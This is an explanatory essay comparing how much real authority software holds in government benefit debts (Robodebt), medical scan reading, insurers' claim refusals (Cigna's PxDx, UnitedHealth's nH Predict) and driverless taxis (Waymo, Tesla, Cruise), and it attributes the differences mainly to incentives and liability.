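Both governments gave authority to software that performed badly, so better technology cannot explain the decision. Incentives explain it better, because an agency that collects a false debt gains money from its mistake, which makes its loss share negative. David Blanchard, a lawyer for Michigan claimants quoted in the AI Incident Database, accused the state of "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless".

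The Australian government as a whole was losing money on Robodebt even before the refunds. The Independent puts the total cost of redress at about A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts. Ministers had a political incentive because they could announce savings in the 2015 budget, while most of the refunds and compensation came between 2020 and 2026. The officials who designed the scheme could please their ministers by finding savings and would not personally pay any of the later costs.

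Incompetence explains some of what happened. Human Services launched the online system without properly evaluating its trials or testing the screens that recipients would use. The software sometimes counted the same job twice because it treated two versions of an employer's name as different employers. Officials also overestimated the number and size of the debts they would find. But incompetence does not explain why the Cabinet proposal did not mention income averaging a few weeks after officials had told ministers that the law needed to change, or why officials misled the Ombudsman two years later.

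Some people probably believed in the method. Compliance officers had used averaging before, recipients had a chance to correct the figures, and the Ombudsman had approved the system. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the anti-corruption agency blamed departments' shortcomings for Morrison not realising that their advice was misleading. Many junior staff would have had no reason to know about the 2014 warning.

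Sincere belief is a much less convincing explanation for the actions of senior officials who had seen the legal advice. If they were confident that averaging was lawful, they had a chance to have a court confirm it in *Masterton*, but the department avoided that test. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in 2015 thought the proposal no longer used averaging. Incentives probably explain why the government wanted Robodebt and ignored warnings about it. Incompetence made the scheme worse, and sincere belief among those who knew less made it easier to continue.

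### Benefit automation with fewer disputes

Governments also automate benefits in ways that cause little trouble. Since 2019, software in Estonia has checked the population register for new births, worked out which family benefits the parents can receive and sent them an offer, which they only have to confirm. Parents who might have forgotten to apply now receive the money, which can increase spending, so a wish to cut benefits cannot explain all automation. Estonia still saves on paperwork, and ministers can take credit for a convenient service.

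The Estonian system is easier to get right than Robodebt was. Births are recorded, so the software does not have to estimate them, and parents who see a mistake can correct it before they lose any money. Australia has moved in the same direction since Robodebt ended. Services Australia, which took over from Human Services, now fills in many recipients' income reports from employers' payday records, and recipients check the figures before submitting them.

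Accurate records can still lead to disputes. Britain's Universal Credit uses employers' monthly pay data, but some workers whose payday fell near the end of the month appeared to receive two salaries in one month and none in the next. Their benefits rose and fell sharply even though their pay had not changed. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by failing to fix this.

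A low number of disputes is also weak evidence that a system works. Hardly any Robodebt cases reached the tribunal, because recipients could not tell how the department had calculated their debts and many lacked the confidence or means to appeal. Agencies would learn more if staff investigated a random sample of automated decisions, including unchallenged ones.

### New law in Australia and the United Kingdom

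The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how their systems work, publish the rules and algorithms, and give people a clear way to seek review. The commission also proposed a body to audit the systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle in November 2023, but putting them into law has taken longer. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still asking for stronger regulation.

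Narrower amendments to Australia's Privacy Act take effect on December 10, 2026. They will require federal agencies and many businesses to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions software makes or substantially helps to make, and what personal information it uses. This might have alerted recipients of Robodebt notices to the use of their tax records, but it would not have given them a right to have a person check the result.

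Until 2020, Australian officials also used an older form of averaging called "income apportionment". When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, they spread the pay across both. This was less approximate than Robodebt's averaging because it used actual payslips, but it too lacked a proper legal basis. In late 2025 Parliament made the method lawful retrospectively and set up a scheme to compensate some of the people affected.

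The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, the limit on solely automated decisions that drivers used against Uber. Its main provisions on such decisions took effect in February 2026. The act permits these decisions more widely but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the test the Amsterdam court applied to Uber.

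The change may matter less for benefits than for other services, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed British officials to have computers make benefit decisions. A second law, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, lets the benefits department require banks to identify claimants who may have too much in savings to qualify. Ministers told Parliament that a match would not itself prove wrongdoing, and that staff would investigate before deciding whether to change anyone's benefits.

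## Medicine: algorithms that read scans and algorithms that refuse claims

Radiologists sign reports on scans that software may also have read, and insurers' doctors sign refusals to pay that software may have prepared. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists in an experiment averaged 2.8 minutes per patient. According to ProPublica, doctors at the insurer Cigna averaged 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through an automated procedure in 2022. Doctors have formal authority in both cases, but Cigna's much simpler software seems to have had far more real authority than the software that reads scans.

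### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, which two radiologists normally read. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software therefore had authority over the second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

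Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026. The detection rates in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
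| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If every mammogram normally gets two readings, the average fell to 1.12, so about one in eight got a second reading.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported this as a 12 per cent reduction, but the difference could be due to chance, as the results are consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they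 did. The rise in sensitivity is firmer evidence of a benefit, although it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

A shortage of radiologists gives health services a strong reason to use the software. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease pressure on radiologists and free them for other work. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started. Germany also requires two readers, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts that their workload will grow as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

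### When a radiologist and an algorithm share a case

Agarwal and colleagues (a different group from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, an academic program called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

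The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. With the predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's and took about 4 per cent longer. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and fell when its predictions were uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

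The researchers describe how radiologists combined the two sources with an equation:

log odds with AI = 0.88 × log odds without AI + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the AI added to her own knowledge. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent. The AI's score is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If the score were independent evidence, she should raise her estimate to 50 per cent, but under the equation she raises it only to about 30 per cent. If the score reflects only the same shadow, she should stay at 20 per cent.

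Some radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the main reason they used the AI badly.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Their rule minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 a patient. In a hypothetical version, each kind of reader makes this many errors per 100 scans:

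| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans where the AI is confident | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Scans where the AI is unsure | 30 | 20 | 24 |

The AI should decide the first group of scans without a radiologist, because adding one costs money and causes errors. In the second group, a radiologist working alone prevents ten errors per 100 scans for $1,000, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than $100. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction is never the best choice for either group.

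The results from the real data were similar. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Collaboration would be worthwhile far more often if radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own information, so training might change the result.

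This seems to conflict with MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI. But the MASAI software also chose which mammograms got a second reader, and the trial did not measure the effect of that choice separately from the effect of the software's marks on the images. The two studies also involved different diseases and programs. CheXpert dates from 2019, and the radiologists who used it knew they were reading old cases. Both studies support using software to sort cases, and a rule about who signs the report does not cover that kind of authority.

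### Why a radiologist still signs

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would do better within five years. Software now matches or beats many radiologists on particular tasks, but most imaging products still only assist them.

Regulation is one reason doctors still interpret scans. American states license people to practise medicine, and federal rules require a qualified doctor to interpret each mammogram. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also clears each product for a stated use, so a company cannot sell software as a replacement for doctors if the agency cleared it as an aid.

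Payment rules reinforce this. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, generally pays separately for taking a scan and for a doctor's interpretation. Suppose it pays $10 for the interpretation, a radiologist costs the hospital $9 and software costs $1. The hospital makes $1 if the radiologist reads the scan. If the software reads it alone, the hospital cannot claim the fee and loses $1, however accurate the software is.

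A patient whose radiologist misses a tumour can sue the radiologist, and often the hospital. If no doctor had read the scan, the hospital or the software company would have to answer the claim. A company that sold the same program to 500 hospitals could face hundreds of claims from one fault, so it has good reason to insist that a doctor make the final decision.

Hospitals also have a technical reason for caution, because software can fail on images unlike those its developers tested it on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems and found that it did noticeably worse at a third. Similar programs could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and could use that to help predict pneumonia, since it was much more common at one hospital than the other. Software also detects only what its developers trained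 it to find. CheXpert covers 14 findings, while a radiologist is responsible for anything important in the image.

### An eye test that needs no specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and untreated damage can cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first autonomous AI diagnostic system it had authorised. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then reports whether the patient should see a specialist or return in a year, and no doctor interprets the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected about 87 per cent of those with the eye disease and cleared about 90 per cent of those without it.

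Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the test's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, as the American Medical Association says developers of autonomous systems should. A family doctor cannot check the software's reading of a retina, so she would have little reason to use the test if she were liable for its mistakes. In 2021 the test got its own billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging with autonomous analysis, and in 2022 Medicare set a national price, so clinics could charge for a result that no doctor had produced.

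The task was also easier to delegate than most radiology work. The software looks for one disease, and a specialist examines everyone it refers. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, so their alternative to the software was often no test.

The test remained uncommon despite permission, payment and insurance. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for AI tests of this kind in a large national database. Fixed costs may explain part of this, because a clinic with few diabetic patients would rarely use the special camera. In 2024 the FDA cleared a rival autonomous test, AEYE-DS, for use with a handheld camera, which should make it easier for small clinics to offer.

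In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal. Radiologists report on the rest. This division of work is close to the one that Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

### Cigna's PxDx list

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found in 2023 that the system flagged claims that did not match the list and sent them to Cigna's doctors, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way.

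Cigna introduced PxDx more than a decade before the investigation, and the procedure needed no advanced AI. Former executives said that refusing a claim the usual way, after review by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to question them. PxDx removed most of the cost of review, which made refusing small claims profitable.

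In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to an internal presentation, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Cigna added the test, although it acknowledged in the presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

Cigna estimated in another document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Suppose Cigna refuses 1,000 claims of $135 each and 50 patients appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds and costs $300 to handle, Cigna spends $21,750 and keeps $113,250, and it would keep that much even if all 1,000 refusals were wrong. If doctors reviewed each claim at $300, Cigna would spend $300,000 to save $135,000.

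Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, which is longer than most people would spend pursuing $350.

Appeals are more common when patients need approval before treatment. ProPublica reported figures from a congressional committee showing that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of Medicare, appealed about one in five such refusals and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

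Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. It also denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the list, defended it more openly. He said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, that reviewing each one by hand would be inefficient, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. He also said it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars". Some of that money would have gone to employers, because Cigna administers health plans as well as insuring them.

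### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth's software concerns much larger decisions. After a hospital stay, an older patient may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and a private Medicare Advantage plan pays only while it considers the care necessary. A UnitedHealth company, naviHealth, manages these decisions and uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will stay based on similar patients.

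Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it let nH Predict decide claims in place of doctors, whatever a patient's own doctor recommended (DLA Piper, 2025). Their complaint also claims, though no court has tested the figures, that more than 90 per cent of refusals are reversed on appeal but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

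UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a very different account. It states that only doctors refuse coverage, after reviewing each case and without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it, and they pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. The coordinators use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary.

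Even on this account, the software may have some influence. An early review date gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying, although a coordinator chooses the date and a doctor must make any refusal. nH Predict's real authority depends on how often coordinators depart from its estimate.

The court has so far ruled on what the case may cover and what evidence the patients may see.

| Question | Position so far |
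|---|---|
| Did nH Predict replace doctors in refusing coverage? | Alleged by patients, denied by UnitedHealth, undecided |
| Can patients sue under state law? | Only for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with it (February 2025) |
| Must UnitedHealth disclose the program's purpose and expected savings? | Yes, but not its source code (March 2026) |
| Must it disclose how it assessed and paid coordinators? | Yes (March 2026) |

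The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company changed the care manager and the software at the same time, so the increase does not show what effect the software had on its own.

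UnitedHealth has given up one use of nH Predict. It says coordinators have not used the program to approve admissions to nursing facilities since May 2023, a month after the government published new rules on how Medicare Advantage plans judge medical need and six months before the lawsuit. The company gives no reason in its filing.

According to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients want compensation for the extra amount that customers paid for their plans because of the alleged practice. If they succeed, UnitedHealth could owe money to people who never appealed, and its loss share would rise sharply. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

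### New limits and new delegations

Several American states now require a clinician to make refusals. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such refusals. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review them personally and use independent judgment. These laws generally still let insurers use software to approve care. They leave out many patients, because federal law largely overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage and for employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

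Arizona's rule comes closest to addressing what Cigna's doctors reportedly did. A law that only requires a doctor to make the decision may change little if the doctor can still sign 50 refusals in ten seconds.

The federal government has brought more software into traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval before treatment. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for approval of certain services, including nerve stimulators and some knee operations. If a provider doesn't request approval first, the claim is reviewed before payment.

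Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent. If the share were 10 per cent, a company would earn $500 by stopping a $5,000 operation and nothing by approving it. The government adjusts the payments for quality and requires a licensed clinician to make every refusal. These safeguards must counter a financial reward for refusing, and the company that collects the reward also employs or hires the clinician.

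Utah has let software make a decision in the patient's favour. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's approval. A doctor has already prescribed the medicine, and the pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic charges $4 and has malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions. As with the eye test, a company took on liability before its software acted alone. A wrong renewal can still do harm, for example if a patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test.

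### Accuracy, the cost of errors or liability

Accuracy does not explain the contrast well. Imaging software that outperformed most radiologists in an experiment still needs a doctor's signature, while Cigna settled hundreds of thousands of claims using a list that took no account of patients' records. Accuracy does matter in imaging, because the FDA requires evidence of it before a company can sell an autonomous test, but Cigna needed no such clearance for PxDx.

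The severity of each error explains more. A missed cancer can kill, while a wrongly refused blood test costs a few hundred dollars, so the break-even error rate should be much lower for scans. But the eye test operates autonomously even though it can miss a disease that causes blindness.

Liability fits both cases and is probably the best single explanation. A hospital that misses a cancer may have to pay for the resulting harm, sometimes millions of dollars. Under federal employee-benefits law, a patient who successfully sues her employer's health plan over a refusal can usually recover only the benefit itself and perhaps legal costs, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 test risks little more than $350. Payment rules reinforce these incentives, since a hospital loses its fee if no doctor interprets the scan and an insurer keeps its money if nobody appeals.

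The comparison is unfair to insurers in some respects. A radiologist estimates whether a disease is present, while PxDx applied a rule about what Cigna would pay for. A computer can apply a clear rule more consistently than a person. An insurer can also correct a wrong refusal by paying later, at least when the patient has already had the treatment. But if a patient leaves a nursing facility because she cannot afford to stay, a later payment may not restore what she loses.

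The evidence is also better for scan reading than for claim refusals. Researchers followed the women in the Swedish trial for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. Public information about PxDx and nH Predict comes mainly from leaked documents, former employees and court filings by parties with money at stake. As with automated benefit decisions, reviewing a random sample of refusals would give a better estimate of how many were wrong.

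## Driverless cars

Companies have long had strong reasons to let software drive taxis. Under Uber's older pricing in London, drivers received about three-quarters of each fare, so a company that needed no driver could charge passengers less and still keep far more. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its driverless taxi business. Yet the public could not hail a driverless car until October 2020, when Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service in Phoenix. Waymo had begun as a Google project in 2009, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

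### Promises and what followed

| Date | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla expected complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began carrying the public with no employee in the car in January 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford planned to mass-produce taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| September 2016 | Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
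| November 2017 | GM planned driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Cruise first carried the public without a driver in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo planned up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | It had about 3,000 cars and 500,000 paid trips a week in early 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 50 cars in its Austin service in June 2026 |

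The 2026 figures for Waymo come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, and those for Tesla in Austin from Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

These missed dates are the best evidence for the capability explanation in any of the cases. The companies had money and engineers, and states such as Arizona and Texas were willing to let them operate without drivers, but the companies mostly lacked a car that could drive itself well enough.

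Some of the forecasts may also have been sales talk. Tesla has charged customers thousands of dollars for a package called Full Self-Driving. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) reports that the company has since told buyers whose cars have an older computer that those cars cannot drive unsupervised. Tesla also planned to offer robotaxis to half the US population by the end of 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Robotaxi is heading to five new cities in the U.S*. At the end of that year, its service was running in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

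### Helping a driver and replacing one

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can steer and brake, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In a Level 3 car, which is rare, a person needs to drive only when the car alerts them to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo, drives with no human supervision under certain conditions, for instance within a mapped area. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere, do not exist.

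A Level 2 car acts unless the driver vetoes it. The shop's clerk had until the evening to stop a refund, but a driver whose car drifts towards a parked lorry may have two seconds. IIHS notes that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A better system can make drivers less attentive, because someone who has not needed to intervene for a month has less reason to watch the road.

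In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to police, the employee supervising it had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors charged the employee but not Uber. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive. A company can therefore sell software that still makes dangerous mistakes at Level 2 but not at Level 4, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to catch the mistakes and usually takes the blame if she doesn't.

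### Rare situations

Software could handle ordinary traffic long before it could handle the many rare situations that drivers meet, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. Suppose one of these comes up once in a million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years. Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271 million by the end of June, according to Waymo. They therefore drove about 17 million miles a month and would meet the same situation about 17 times a month.

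Rare situations can also affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived together that cars waited in the road and held up traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

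### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are so uncommon that a company needs an enormous amount of driving to measure them. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, then:

chance of no fatal crash = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles between fatal crashes)

A fleet with an average fatal crash rate has a chance of e^(−3), or about 5 per cent, of driving three times the average distance between fatal crashes without having one. If a fleet does drive that far without a fatal crash, its owner can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet's rate is no worse than average.

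The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles that year, or one every 91 million miles. The distance between fatal crashes is slightly longer, because some crashes kill more than one person. At this death rate, the fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years at an average of 25 miles an hour, day and night.

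In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same kind of calculation. Using a rate of 1.09, they got 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before companies started selling the cars.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, so the simple calculation no longer applies. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in one of the other vehicles. A fleet with one fatal crash on its record needs about 4.7 times the average distance, or some 430 million miles, even if somebody else caused the crash.

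Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which average is used. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Engineers also keep changing the software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

No company could have had this evidence before it started, so managers and regulators had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Their incentives could affect that decision even when the obstacle was technical.

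### Waymo and Tesla

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers | Mainly cameras |
| California | Has permits to carry paying passengers without a driver | Must have a safety driver in every car |
| Texas | Operates with nobody at the wheel | Operates with nobody at the wheel |
| Remote staff | Answer questions from the car, while the software keeps driving | Can also drive the car slowly as a last resort |
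| Who answers for the car's mistakes | Waymo | Tesla in its own taxis, usually the driver in a customer's supervised car |

Tesla relies on cameras partly because lidar and radar would add to the price of every car it sells. That matters more to a company selling millions of cars than to one running a few thousand taxis all day. Cameras alone give the software less information in darkness or fog, although Tesla argues that people also drive by sight.

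California requires evidence from each stage of testing before it lets a company remove the driver. By early 2026 Tesla had not applied for a driverless permit there. Texas had no permit system until 2026, and its new one relies heavily on companies' own statements that their cars meet the requirements. Tesla keeps a person at the wheel in California but not in Texas mainly because the states' rules differ.

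Like the maker of the autonomous eye test, Waymo takes on liability when it removes the human who would otherwise carry it. Tesla's share of the losses also rises when it removes the driver, but it already bears some of them when there is one. In August 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash, in which a driver using its Autopilot system had reached for his phone, and ordered the company to pay $243 million.

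The law took longer to adapt small penalties to driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of violations to the company.

### The two services in late 2026

Waymo was open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state data to count 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles, so removing the driver has not solved every problem of running a taxi business.

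Tesla is much smaller but growing quickly. According to accounts of its expansion, by October it operated in parts of six metropolitan areas, besides its supervised service in the Bay Area. Its cars had by then driven nearly 2 million miles unsupervised, less than a hundredth of Waymo's total. Tesla opened rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) lists 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered for driverless use in Texas in mid-November, but a registered car may not be carrying passengers. UA.News reports that Tesla may let customers' own cars drive unsupervised inside its robotaxi zones from the second quarter of 2027.

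Tesla described its unsupervised driving up to July 2026, a total of 380,000 miles, as free of notable incidents, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). At the human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have about a one in four chance of having none. Tesla's record was too short to show much about safety. By September, the company had removed its safety monitors from most of its service outside the Bay Area.

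### Waymo's crash record

*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared 127 million driverless Waymo miles, up to September 2025, with human driving in the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took human crashes and mileage from 2023 and adjusted them to match where and when Waymo's cars drove. The adjustment matters because overnight driving is more dangerous and makes up four times as large a share of Waymo's driving as of people's.

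| Crashes involving | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77–88% lower |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 86% lower | 80–93% lower |
| A serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78–100% lower |

The researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result, but the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review, and the crash reports come from a federal database that outsiders can check. The comparison covers surface streets, not freeways. Waymo acknowledges that fatal crashes are still too rare to compare directly, so the study cannot establish the effect on deaths alone.

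IIHS provides a more independent check, although it too had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix but 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

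*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars, which found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury insurance claims than for human drivers.

Outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons for most of Waymo's competitors because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes across every company that files reports, but this method cannot show how often each company's vehicles crash.

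### Cruise

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*.

Cruise showed officials a video the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the part where the car dragged the woman, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that its staff had meant to play the video without commentary, had connection problems while showing it, and did not point out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

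The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to a state commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine, after admitting it had submitted a false report. GM stopped funding its robotaxis that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the technology into driver assistance.

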